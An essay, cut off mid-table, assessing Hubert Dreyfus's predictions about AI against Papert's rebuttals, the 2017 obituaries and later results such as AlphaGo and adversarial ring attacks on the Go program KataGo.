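# How obituaries and later commentators judged Hubert Dreyfus's predictions about AI

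## What did Dreyfus say computers could not do?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then at the University of California, Berkeley. Philosophers know him as an interpreter of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who worked in phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it. Most other people know him as a critic of artificial intelligence (AI). From 1965 into the 1990s he argued that the programs researchers were then writing would not reach human intelligence. Whether he was right depends heavily on the claim, because some of his claims described the programs of the day, some were forecasts, and some were arguments that certain kinds of machines could never do certain things.

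Dreyfus was criticizing symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1950s to the early 1980s. A symbolic program stores knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by written rules. Given "Rex is a dog" and a rule that turns "X is a dog" into "X is an animal", it will produce "Rex is an animal". It does this only by matching the form of the symbols, without using any knowledge of what a dog is. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), the approach assumes that perceiving, reasoning and using language all consist of following rules like this, so a computer with the right rules would have real intelligence, just as a laboratory diamond is a real diamond.

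In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

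Dreyfus became interested in AI through his students at MIT, who told him that computers had made the theories of knowledge he was teaching obsolete. His brother Stuart worked on computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and RAND hired Dreyfus to assess Simon and Allen Newell's work. Newell and Simon objected to his assessment, but according to Brey, RAND released it anyway.

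### Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and reported that all four had gone much the same way, with quick early success, or at least early promise, and then a stall. For example, five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and the main result was a better understanding of how hard syntax and meaning are.

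Dreyfus thought harder tasks needed something different from the methods used on easier ones, while researchers assumed they needed more of the same. Symbolic programs search through explicit possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows very rapidly as the task gets larger. Dreyfus argued that people mostly don't search, and he named three things they do instead.

Dreyfus took the term "fringe consciousness" from the psychologist William James. It means the background awareness that directs attention without explicit search. His example is a chess player thinking aloud in one of Newell and Simon's studies, who first remarks that an enemy rook is undefended and only then works through moves and replies. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions per move, which leaves little room for checking every piece and its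 possible defenders first. Dreyfus concluded that the player's background awareness of the whole board had made the rook's part of it look interesting. He called this "zeroing in" and contrasted it with the "counting out" that programs do.

Essence/accident discrimination means telling what matters in a problem from what does not, without checking every feature. Dreyfus argued that a logic program by Newell, Shaw and Simon did not do this itself. Its planning routine first solved a simplified version of a problem, which relied on sorting twelve logical operations into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones. That sorting required the insight, and the programmers did it before the program ran.

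Ambiguity tolerance means using context to settle a meaning well enough for the purpose, without making it fully precise. "Stand near me" means a different distance when said to a child in a crowd than when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, but neither listener needs an exact figure. Dreyfus relied on Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on machine translation, who used the example "The box was in the pen". A reader who knows that a child has been looking for a toy box takes "pen" to mean a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel held that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work that out.

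Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four classes, according to how much each depends on these human abilities.

| Class | Examples Dreyfus gave | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | memory games, word-by-word translation with a mechanical dictionary, mazes by trial and error | Yes |
| Nonformal | riddles, translating a natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | No |
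| Simple-formal | nim, tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Yes |
| Complex-formal | chess, Go, complex combinatorial problems, recognising complex patterns in noise | Only to a small extent |

Dreyfus named Go, along with chess, as a game that requires global intuition as well as detailed calculation. He wrote that significant progress on nonformal and complex-formal activity "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype of such a computer was the human brain.

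That phrase could refer to hardware or to method. Dreyfus spoke of "non-digital automata" as the long-run hope, which sounds like a point about hardware. But he also granted that a digital computer with enough memory and time could simulate any physical system, including a brain. He dismissed this as useless in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He more firmly ruled out getting intelligence from explicit facts and rules.

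Dreyfus argued that the stall in nonformal activity was permanent. In betting on a horse race, for example, age, jockey and past form are usually enough to go on, but occasionally the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner decides the race. A program would never finish examining every such factor, but if it left some out, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. A higher-level program could pick out the relevant factors, but it would need its own way of telling which are relevant, and so on up the levels until a human steps in. Language adds circularity to this regress, because each word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are equally unsettled.

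### Chess as the worked case

People most often confused Dreyfus's reports, forecasts and claims of impossibility when discussing chess, although the three are easiest to tell apart there.

Dreyfus reported that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". As evidence, he cited the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, which lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. He added that the deadline Simon had set for a program to become world champion was only two years away.

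Many readers took this to mean that no program would ever play decent chess. While one of Dreyfus's follow-up essays was in press, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus lost badly. Papert recounts what followed with some relish in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). The computing newsletter SIGART printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that this misquoted him, since he had stated a fact about existing programs, not made a prediction.

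Dreyfus seems to have been right about that one sentence, since it is in the present tense and, by Papert's own account, the strong program came later. But his critics could also cite sentences that were forecasts, though they gave no dates. Dreyfus put chess in a class where significant progress required a new sort of computer, and he wrote that the boundary of what programs could do "is near". He also said of heuristic programs, which save time by discarding unpromising lines of play, that there would always be games people could win and machines could not.

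Dreyfus hedged his claims of impossibility more when he wrote about chess. He argued that a good program must judge when a piece is in danger, which depends on factors such as who is ahead, who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is coming, and that these depend in turn on what is in danger. A full definition of danger would therefore send the program round in a loop, while a crude one would make it play crudely. He said a human player makes the notion as precise as the move requires, which a digital computer "by definition" cannot do. But he conceded that chess is finite, so a machine could in principle calculate the whole game, and that for such games his objection about missed winning lines was only practical. He wrote that only experiment would show how far faster machines and cleverer programs could go, so a reader could take his report as offering either a proof or a hunch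 about the limits of computer chess.

Papert challenged Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary of what computers could do by asking whether Mac Hack, which played creditable tournament chess, was a "significant" development. If it was, Dreyfus's method had failed its first test. If it was not, the boundary lay above the level of most human players, and Dreyfus had no grounds for calling researchers deluded for hoping to match ordinary people.

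### Papert's budget of fallacies

Papert's memo, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", is rude, but it is also the most detailed technical reply from the period, and much of its criticism is correct.

The central charge is that Dreyfus took his own failure to imagine an algorithm as proof that none exists, an error Papert called the "unthinkable fallacy". Dreyfus had argued that a program could never start working out what words mean, because each word's meaning depends on its context and the context depends on the other words. Papert replied that by the same reasoning nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since finding each unknown requires knowing the other. The solution is x = 100, y = 1. Programmers also routinely defined functions in terms of themselves without causing an endless loop.

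This removes the circle as a logical obstacle, but it doesn't supply the equations for a paragraph of English, and Papert did not claim that it did. He granted that resolving ambiguity was a serious problem for programs that dealt with speech, vision or text, but he complained that Dreyfus had not shown where the difficulty lay.

Papert also criticized the distinction between checkers and chess, on which the distinction between simple-formal and complex-formal activity partly rests. Dreyfus had written that in checkers one can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves at about seven, so looking twenty moves ahead would mean examining 7²⁰, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁶, lines of play. A machine examining one every microsecond would need about 2,500 years, so the best checkers program of the time plainly wasn't doing that. The difference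 between the two games therefore looks more like one of degree, and of how much work programmers had put into each.

In hindsight, the most important point in Papert's memo is probably that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, and never asked what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous".

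In a 1967 article, Dreyfus called the outlook for a ping-pong-playing robot "not very promising". He described an MIT robot with an electronic eye and a mechanical hand that took minutes to pick up a block. He reasoned that a more flexible arm would need even longer calculations, which in ping-pong must finish before the ball arrives. Papert answered that the researchers had deliberately chosen a slow eye because it was easier to write programs for. He said they had cut the time tenfold while the article was in press, that slightly different equipment would reduce it to a fraction of a second, and that the same robot had already caught a thrown ball. Papert himself had started the ping-pong story as a joke. He was not quite fair to Dreyfus, whom he summarised as doubting that the arm could move fast enough, when the passage is about how long the calculations take. But Dreyfus's prediction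 was an engineering forecast based on an accidental feature of one experiment, and phenomenology gave it no support.

Papert also criticized the reports. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of early papers, which alone might explain an impression of early success followed by stagnation. Dreyfus had also quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that chess programs could answer master play correctly into the middle game, but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when the programs go wrong, they go very wrong.

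The philosopher Bernard Williams made a calmer but more fundamental objection in The New York Review of Books in November 1973. He argued that telling the essential from the inessential is a large part of solving a problem, not a special human technique for doing so. Saying that machines can't do it therefore only repeats the claim that they can't solve the problem. "Zeroing in" may name a particular kind of experience, in which the data seem to arrange themselves. Perhaps no machine could have that experience, but Dreyfus had given no reason to think a machine would need it.

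### Assumptions, bodies and later editions

Williams was reviewing *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), which expanded the RAND report. The book lists only three of Simon's predictions, leaving out the one about music. The larger change is that Dreyfus now attributed four separate assumptions to his opponents. In 1965 he had accused them of one mistake, the "associationist assumption" that thinking breaks down into simple, definite steps.

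The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as its switches. Dreyfus had already cited evidence in 1965 that neurons also behave like analogue devices, combining signals of graded strength. The psychological assumption is that the mind, whatever the brain is doing, works by applying formal rules to symbols. The epistemological assumption is that rules can capture everything people know, whether or not people use those rules. These three assumptions rest on the ontological assumption that the world, as people can know it, consists of definite facts that each make sense apart from the others.

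Brey regards the attack on the epistemological assumption as the most important, and the logic of the case supports him. Even if people don't think in rules, a machine might still get the same results by using them. That hope fails only if knowledge can't be written down as rules. Brey illustrates the difficulty with the word "hot", which can refer to temperature or spice. A program could be given a rule that checks whether the text is about food, but that rule doesn't settle the meaning when the text describes a Mexican dish just out of the oven, because either sense could apply.

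The embodiment claim also became more prominent after 1965. In the RAND report, Dreyfus mentioned the idea, credited Merleau-Ponty and declined to defend it. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) gave it a whole chapter, which opens by placing AI researchers in a tradition from Plato to Descartes that treats the body as an obstacle to reason. Dreyfus argued that human-like intelligence requires a body, needs and an upbringing much like ours, because these make some things in a situation stand out as relevant. For example, someone who wants to get home from the supermarket doesn't survey neutral facts about the car park and then assign each a significance.

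Brey complains that it is unclear how strong this claim is. It might mean that intelligence cannot exist without a body, which is implausible for abstract thought, since people who lose the use of their limbs can still reason. Or it might mean that intelligence cannot develop without a body, which is easier to defend, since children first learn to count and speak by handling things. On either reading, Dreyfus accepted that an artefact could think. He wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one, with sense organs and a body, would no doubt be intelligent, but he didn't think anyone was building one or could with the science of the time.

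In the new introduction to the 1979 edition, Dreyfus discussed what researchers had started calling the commonsense-knowledge problem. Programs could not follow simple children's stories, and researchers generally hoped to solve this by storing enough facts, perhaps ten million. Dreyfus answered that common sense is mostly know-how, or skill in dealing with things and people, and that trying to turn it into a list of beliefs was hopeless. He later admitted that at the time he had no argument against anyone who thought skills could themselves be written down as rules.

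*Mind over Machine* (1986), which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, describes how people become experts. A beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the centre. With experience, the player learns to see meaningful patterns, then to judge positions by goals, then to grasp at once where a game is heading. A grandmaster sees the move immediately. The brothers saw no reason to think that experts still followed the beginner's rules unconsciously, any more than a practised cyclist rides on invisible training wheels. Critics replied that this described how expertise feels, and that rules must be producing it because nothing else could. The brothers suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations paired with successful responses, but Dreyfus later called this idea vague and implausible.

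By the third edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) had a better answer to the question of what could replace symbolic AI. He welcomed neural networks, programs that adjust many simple connections by training on examples, though with reservations. He presented the book as a view of a closed chapter of history, writing that symbolic AI had reached a dead end and that there was no reason to think it could ever succeed. He described everything he had written since 1965 as revised attempts to justify an intuition, drawn from his reading of Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Wittgenstein, that the programme would eventually fail. By his own account, then, he made the forecast first and changed his reasons for it over twenty-seven years. He also gave up, or at least declined to repeat, his strongest early claim, acknowledging that the failure of symbolic AI did not show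 it was impossible, because no one had found a proof of that.

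## What did the obituaries say about his record on AI?

When Dreyfus died on 22 April 2017, people had been judging his record on AI for more than two decades. Daniel Crevier, an AI researcher who published a history of the field in 1993, wrote that time had proven "the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments". According to Crevier, few researchers still believed by the early 1970s that neurons worked like digital switches, so nobody bothered to argue with Dreyfus about that. The assumption that the mind applies formal rules to symbols mattered more. Crevier reported that researchers held it in 1965 but had dropped it by 1993 and continued their work. He added that they might have acted on Dreyfus's suggestions much earlier if Dreyfus had been less aggressive.

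Pamela McCorduck, another historian of AI, doubted that Dreyfus had influenced the field at all. In the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, she wrote that progress had come piecemeal, as researchers worked on particular hard problems, and "owes nothing to Dreyfus". The book first came out in 1979, so the remark may predate that edition. She also thought his derision had put off anyone he might have enlightened. Crevier and McCorduck could both be right, since Dreyfus's criticisms could have been correct without influencing the field.

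Dreyfus himself was less guarded: Nicholas Fearn, in a 2007 survey of contemporary philosophy, quoted him as saying "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up," where "they" presumably meant the researchers who had worked on symbolic AI. But in a paper that year, Dreyfus was still criticizing newer robots and programs, including some whose designers drew on Heidegger, so he can't have thought the whole argument about AI was finished.

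All three verdicts came before about 2012, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) became the dominant approach in AI. People writing about Dreyfus in 2017 had seen about five years of its results, and in 2016 AlphaGo, a neural-network program, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol.

### The notices of 2017

In four of the main notices, writers at Harvard, Prospect, Times Higher Education and Berkeley describe Dreyfus's critique or its reception, but none of them tests it against deep learning or AlphaGo.

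Sean D. Kelly, a former student and co-author, wrote the Harvard Department of Philosophy's *In Memoriam* (2017) and gave two of its eleven paragraphs to AI. He explained that Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy because early success had hidden the fact that the research was pointed in the wrong direction from the start. He also repeated a quip by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, that researchers were like someone who thinks the first monkey to climb a tree has made progress towards a moon flight. The monkey does get higher, but by a method that will never reach the moon. Kelly didn't discuss whether the comparison still applied in 2017, after AlphaGo.

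He wrote instead about how the critique hurt Dreyfus at MIT. The university delayed its decision on his tenure, partly because powerful AI researchers there objected to the critique. Dreyfus moved to Berkeley in 1968, soon after MIT finally gave him tenure. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, remembered being the only member of the AI community willing to be seen eating lunch with Dreyfus.

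Prospect's *Hubert L Dreyfus (1927-2017)* (2017), whose title has the wrong birth year, quotes a much bolder claim from *Mind over Machine*, that human intelligence "can never be replaced with machine intelligence", because people are not thinking machines themselves. This follows only if, as he also claimed, nobody can write human know-how down as rules. The obituary includes some of his support for that claim, noting that thinking about rules gets in the way of a skilled basketball player's dribbling.

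The same obituarist described AI as working out the rules people follow and programming them into a computer. That was a fair description of symbolic AI, but by 2017 it was badly out of date for AI in general. A reader new to Dreyfus would not have learned from this obituary that the field had largely moved on from the method he attacked.

Matthew Reisz, in Times Higher Education's *Hubert Dreyfus, 1929-2017* (2017), called Dreyfus's critique "trenchant" and described him as always sceptical that human reasoning could be reduced to algorithms. Reisz's short notice didn't discuss whether neural networks count against that scepticism, which depends on what "reduced" means. If it means writing out the steps of a person's reasoning, neural networks are consistent with the scepticism and perhaps even support it, since they succeeded without anyone writing out those steps. If it means getting the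 same results from any algorithm at all, they directly challenge it, because computers train and run them by algorithms.

Dreyfus's friend Hans Sluga wrote the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam* in 2020, three years after the other obituaries, but said less about AI than they did. He described *What Computers Can't Do* as much discussed, cited it as an example of what Dreyfus called "applied" philosophy, and listed AI among the technical subjects that continued to interest Dreyfus.

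Part of the explanation is surely that a memorial has purposes other than assessing someone's predictions. Most of these writers were philosophers or colleagues, and they wanted to describe a teacher whose students sat on the floor when the chairs ran out. The Berkeley philosophy department's statement, reproduced in Leiter Reports' *In Memoriam* (2017), praises his work on Heidegger, his teaching and his commitment to students, but doesn't mention AI. Brian Leiter himself mentioned the AI critiques only after the interpretations of Heidegger and Foucault. The Brains Blog's *In Memoriam* (2017) gives AI half a sentence and a link to Kelly's obituary.

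Politeness is probably only part of the explanation, since Sluga recorded a disagreement with his friend about whether Heidegger's philosophy can be separated from his politics. I suspect a bigger reason is that these writers thought Dreyfus had finished his argument with AI long ago, which is roughly what he had been saying since 1992. None of the people who signed these notices was an AI researcher, which may also matter.

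### Notices that came closer to a verdict

The philosopher John Schwenkler, another former student, gave the best explanation of the argument in *A Life of Being-in-the-World*, published in First Things. He built it around the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of a system's representations are relevant in a given situation. A program needs an enormous amount of computation to choose the right ones. Dreyfus held that people don't face this problem, because they are already involved in the situation. One of his favourite examples was passengers in a lift, who shift about until the distance between them feels right, although none of them could say what that distance is. Symbolic systems lack this sense, so Schwenkler took Dreyfus to conclude that they would be "functionally stupid" except at specialised tasks fixed in advance.

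That conclusion is specific enough to test by giving a program tasks nobody prepared it for. But Schwenkler applied it only to symbolic systems and did not mention neural networks. The argument might seem to cover networks too, because they have no body and no stake in what happens, but they learn what is relevant from examples, which the programs Dreyfus studied could not do.

Public Seminar's *Three Philosophical Lives* (2017) mentions neural networks as "an interesting side-note". It observes that the AI establishment had treated Dreyfus with contempt, yet the neural networks and machine learning that came later were much closer to his view than the older AI was. No other 2017 notice comes as close to saying that events had vindicated him. I think this judgment is about half right. Neural networks work without hand-written rules, as Dreyfus said people do. But the piece had just explained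 that, for Dreyfus, computers don't think because they lack bodies with which to be involved in a world, and most neural networks lack bodies too. Their success therefore supports his claim about rules but casts some doubt on his claim about bodies.

The New York Times headlined its obituary "Hubert L. Dreyfus, Philosopher of the Limits of Computers, Dies at 87". The headline identifies his subject but not whether he was right about those limits. A historian of religion quoted that headline at the start of HuffPost's *Hubert L. Dreyfus Dies at 87* and went further, saying Dreyfus had shown that computers do not think "and never will". That overstates his position, since he accepted that an artefact could think. The historian also called strings of 0s and 1s "analog computation", although they are digital. Most of the rest of the tribute is about the resurrection of the dead.

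The Dutch linguist Marc van Oostendorp wrote in *In memoriam Hubert Dreyfus (1929-2017)* that he admired Dreyfus almost without limit as a teacher. He agreed that there was every reason to be critical of claims that a smart computer would arrive soon, especially in 1972. But he had never understood most of the arguments that computers will *never* think, because he couldn't see why the same arguments wouldn't show that people can't think either.

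This is a serious problem for the claim in HuffPost. If a machine can't think because it is only 0s and 1s, it is hard to see how a brain can think when it is only cells. Dreyfus's answer was that people don't think by following rules. If they did, his regress, in which a program needs rules for applying its rules, would stop them from thinking too. But this answer limits his conclusion to machines that depend on explicit rules, and leaves open what a machine built some other way could do.

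### The memorial issue of AI & Society

The journal AI & Society, a sympathetic venue, published a much longer set of tributes to Dreyfus and Weizenbaum, both founding members of its advisory board. Several contributors thought the critique still held. In *From judgment to calculation*, the issue's introductory editorial, Gill (2019) reported that the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh found Dreyfus's arguments against human-like general AI "still highly relevant today". According to Gill, Cathrine Hasse's article defended the claim that AI will never produce truly thinking machines. In *A Long-Standing Encounter*, Rafael Capurro (2018) suggested more mildly that the 1972 book "finds an echo" in research on what algorithms can and can't do.

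Mihai Nadin argued for setting aside Dreyfus's record on AI. As Gill summarised him, the reason to remember Dreyfus and Weizenbaum is "not to adjudicate victory". Nadin acknowledged that Dreyfus had wrongly declared speech recognition impossible, but called this an incidental misreading. He thought readers should look past new records in chess, Go and image identification to the principles at stake. But failed forecasts and new records are the evidence that could count against those principles.

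In *Machine intelligence*, Nadin (2018) cast Dreyfus and Weizenbaum as heretics whom the "high priests" of AI had ridiculed, and called deep learning "extremely effective data processing". He relied on proofs from the 1930s by Gödel, Church and Turing that no mechanical procedure can settle the truth of every mathematical statement. He reasoned that since people do prove theorems, they are not algorithmic machines. This seems to me a bad argument, because nobody has shown that people can settle every statement either.

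David Casacuberta's contribution, as Gill described it, did more to update the critique. Casacuberta started from Dreyfus's account of ethical expertise, in which a beginner follows maxims such as "never lie" and an expert responds to the situation. He then considered neural networks that predict whether someone will repay a debt or reoffend. Such a network finds patterns in past cases, so if a society already discriminates, the network will learn the discrimination. Casacuberta argued that a fair system would need to distinguish how things are from how they should be, a distinction it can't deduce from past examples. His argument makes Dreyfus's work useful for criticizing programs that learn, but it doesn't show whether Dreyfus foresaw what they could do.

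The sociologist Harry Collins remembered years of enjoyable arguments in which neither man changed the other's mind. They disagreed about *why* computers couldn't do certain things. Dreyfus thought it was ultimately because they lacked bodies. Collins thought it was because they weren't members of a society, and that people can acquire this membership through the society's spoken language alone. Collins had since extended his argument to deep learning in a 2018 book, where he questions how far such systems are embedded in society. If Collins was right about language, a program's lack of a body matters much less than Dreyfus thought.

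Jeffrey White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, revisited Dreyfus's 1965 advice that nothing could be done "directly" towards machines with human-like intelligence, and that researchers should aim for a partnership in which computers process discrete symbols in well-structured problems and people do the rest. White also likened the "resistor analogue" that Dreyfus had imagined, a machine that would reach good solutions in something like the way people do, to contemporary machine learning. This reading, which would make Dreyfus look prescient, is generous because today's learning programs run on ordinary digital computers, and Dreyfus had placed his long-run hopes in machines that were not digital.

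White asked whether Dreyfus would give researchers similar advice now, and according to Gill, his answer was largely yes: people and machines should each do what they do best. That advice is hard to dispute, but in 1965 Dreyfus was definite about which tasks belonged to people and which to machines, and he assigned Go mostly to people.

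## How do his claims compare with what neural networks have done?

Dreyfus mostly criticized programs that follow written rules. Neural networks get their abilities from training, so a fair comparison has to start with how they learn and what he said about them when they could still do very little.

### How a neural network learns

*The Concept of ‘Cat Face’* (Taylor, 2016) explains the method using credit card fraud. Suppose a bank knows the size of each purchase (x₁) and its distance from the cardholder's home (x₂). An artificial neuron multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, giving w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the sum passes a threshold, the neuron classes the purchase as fraud. The weights start random. A training procedure compares the neuron's answers with what happened and adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes, so nobody has to write down what fraud looks like.

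A single neuron can only divide the purchases with a straight line. That fails if the fraud occurs in small distant purchases and large local ones. A middle layer solves the problem: one neuron in it can respond to small distant purchases and another to large local ones, and an output neuron flags a purchase when either responds. The hard part is getting the middle neurons to respond to the right things. A procedure called back propagation measures the network's error, E, and works backwards from the output to find how a small change in each weight would affect it. It then changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

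new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Large modern networks have many layers and billions of weights, but they learn by versions of this procedure.

### What Dreyfus expected of networks

In their 1988 paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus compared symbolic AI with neural networks, a rival approach that used computers to imitate networks of neurons. Frank Rosenblatt had built an early neural network, the perceptron, in the 1950s. Interest collapsed around 1970, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had earlier attacked Dreyfus, published a book on the perceptron's limits. The brothers pointed out that the book's mathematics covered only networks without a middle layer. They thought researchers had given up on networks too early, partly because of an old philosophical assumption that acting intelligently in any domain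 requires a theory of that domain.

Neural networks attracted Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus because the networks seemed to need no theory of the skill being learned. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) similarly describes human experts as responding through connections between neurons that past experience has changed. In the 1992 introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus also discussed NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. Researchers trained it from different random starting weights and looked for consistent features inside it that might amount to a theory of pronunciation, but found none.

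His main reservation was about generalisation. A network has to extend its training to new cases of the same type, but the examples alone don't settle what counts as the same type. Dreyfus told a story about an army project to train a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well, even on pictures it hadn't seen, but failed completely when the researchers took a new set. The original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus cited no source and the story is probably a legend, but it illustrates the problem because "sunny" fitted the training pictures just as well as "tank" did.

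Designers can rule out some unwanted generalisations by restricting what a network can learn. Dreyfus objected that the designer would then be supplying the intelligence, and that a restriction suited to one context would fail in another. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that a network might need the size and structure of a human brain, human needs and emotions, and something like a human body to generalise as people do. They wrote that neural-network modelling "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail".

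Dreyfus was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards or costs without being told the correct action. His example is a device learning the shortest route across a city. For each intersection s, it keeps an estimate, V(s), of the distance still to go. After travelling a distance c to the next intersection, s′, it moves V(s) closer to c + V(s′). Over many trips the estimates become accurate, and the device learns which way to turn without building a map.

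Dreyfus thought reinforcement learning fitted human experience, since people learn most skills by trial and error. He also knew that a backgammon program had reached the level of a good tournament player after playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. He called reinforcement learning "a small step in the right direction", but said it still needed a way to assign fairly accurate values to unfamiliar situations and a way to recognise what was relevant. Neither looked achievable to him with what was known at the time. He suspected that accurate generalisation might not matter much in backgammon. He thought substantial progress towards this brain-inspired kind of AI was "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future, because computer memory was limited and so little was known about the brain.

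### AlphaGo

*AI and Play, Part 2* (Hsu, 2020) credits the backgammon program's designer, Gerald Tesauro, with pioneering many of the reinforcement-learning techniques that DeepMind, Google's AI company, later used in AlphaGo.

Go is much harder to search than chess. A player may have up to 361 possible moves, compared with about 38 in chess. It is also hard to write a formula for who is ahead. Nielsen explains in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that strong players describe positions with phrases like "good shape", and that decades of attempts to turn such judgements into rules had produced disappointing programs.

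AlphaGo got around this in four steps:

1. A policy network trained on 150,000 games between good human players, learning to predict the next move.
2. The network played against earlier versions of itself, and further training adjusted its weights so that it won more often. By then it played like a human amateur, without looking ahead at all.
3. A value network learned from self-play to estimate who would win from a given position.
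4. During a real game, a tree search explored possible continuations. At each point it followed the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result the search has found for that move so far, and u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gave the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves the policy network favours and shifts towards those that turn out well.

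In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and learned only by playing itself, without using human games. After three days of training it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

AlphaGo's policy network picks out a few promising moves without working through the others, which is very like what Dreyfus called "zeroing in". Its value network resembles an expert's immediate sense of how a game is going, and its tree search is what he called "counting out". Go needs both zeroing in and counting out, as Dreyfus had said, so AlphaGo fits his description of the game surprisingly well. He had even suggested that a chess player who zeroed in on an interesting area and let a machine count out the alternatives would be "a formidable opponent".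 In AlphaGo, a network does the human's part. Dreyfus was wrong to think that this part required a person or an entirely different sort of computer, since AlphaGo ran on digital hardware.

AlphaGo still searched far more than any person could, and Dreyfus would probably have objected to that. He had complained that the backgammon program compared every possible move, which isn't how people act. But later networks rely less on search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo, a public Go program that learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, can play without search about as well as a top-100 European player.

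AlphaGo Zero also overcomes one of his objections from 1992, that when people choose the training examples, people are supplying the intelligence. This might apply to AlphaGo's first step, but AlphaGo Zero had no human examples, and Hsu reports that DeepMind found training on human knowledge less effective. DeepMind still supplied the rules and the reward for winning. Dreyfus had noted that games have an objective reward and most of life doesn't, and success at Go doesn't refute that.

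### The generalisation problem in KataGo

Go also provides an unusually good test of the generalisation problem, because KataGo is far better than any human, yet people can still tell whether its mistakes are silly. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, or adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. An early adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. After the researchers blocked that tactic, a new adversary learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, and then captured the whole ring. Training this adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

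This adversary loses to human amateurs at Go. Human experts can learn its trick and use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked the improved versions and tried two defences of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The table gives some of the results. "Search" is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move, and about 64 is enough for superhuman play.

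| Version of KataGo | Attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing trick blocked | Ring | None | 100% |
| 2022, with the passing trick blocked | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, original | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gives KataGo a chance to sacrifice two stones needlessly | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with further training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
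| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Small group inside the ring, from the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences helped against attacks KataGo had already seen. But new attackers found variations that fooled it again, even though people find these variations about equally easy to handle. In their other defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the network's design with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too.

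This is very close to what Dreyfus described. KataGo had learned something that worked in its ordinary games but wasn't the concept a human player would have learned, and extra examples corrected particular cases without giving it the concept. A person would presumably have noticed that what they had learned was failing, but KataGo couldn't. The fixed 2022 version, playing without search, lost all 1,048 games.

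However, Dreyfus expected the problem to keep networks from getting very far, and KataGo is superhuman despite it. There is also little evidence here that KataGo needs a body. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore strange positions.

### Claim by claim

The table below compares seven of Dreyfus's claims with later results. The last column matters because a success achieved without written rules does little to test his arguments against them.

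| Subject | Dreyfus's claim | Later result | Date | Had he criticised the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Some experts will go on outperforming the best programs (1979) | Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov | 1997 | Yes: search with a handwritten scoring formula |
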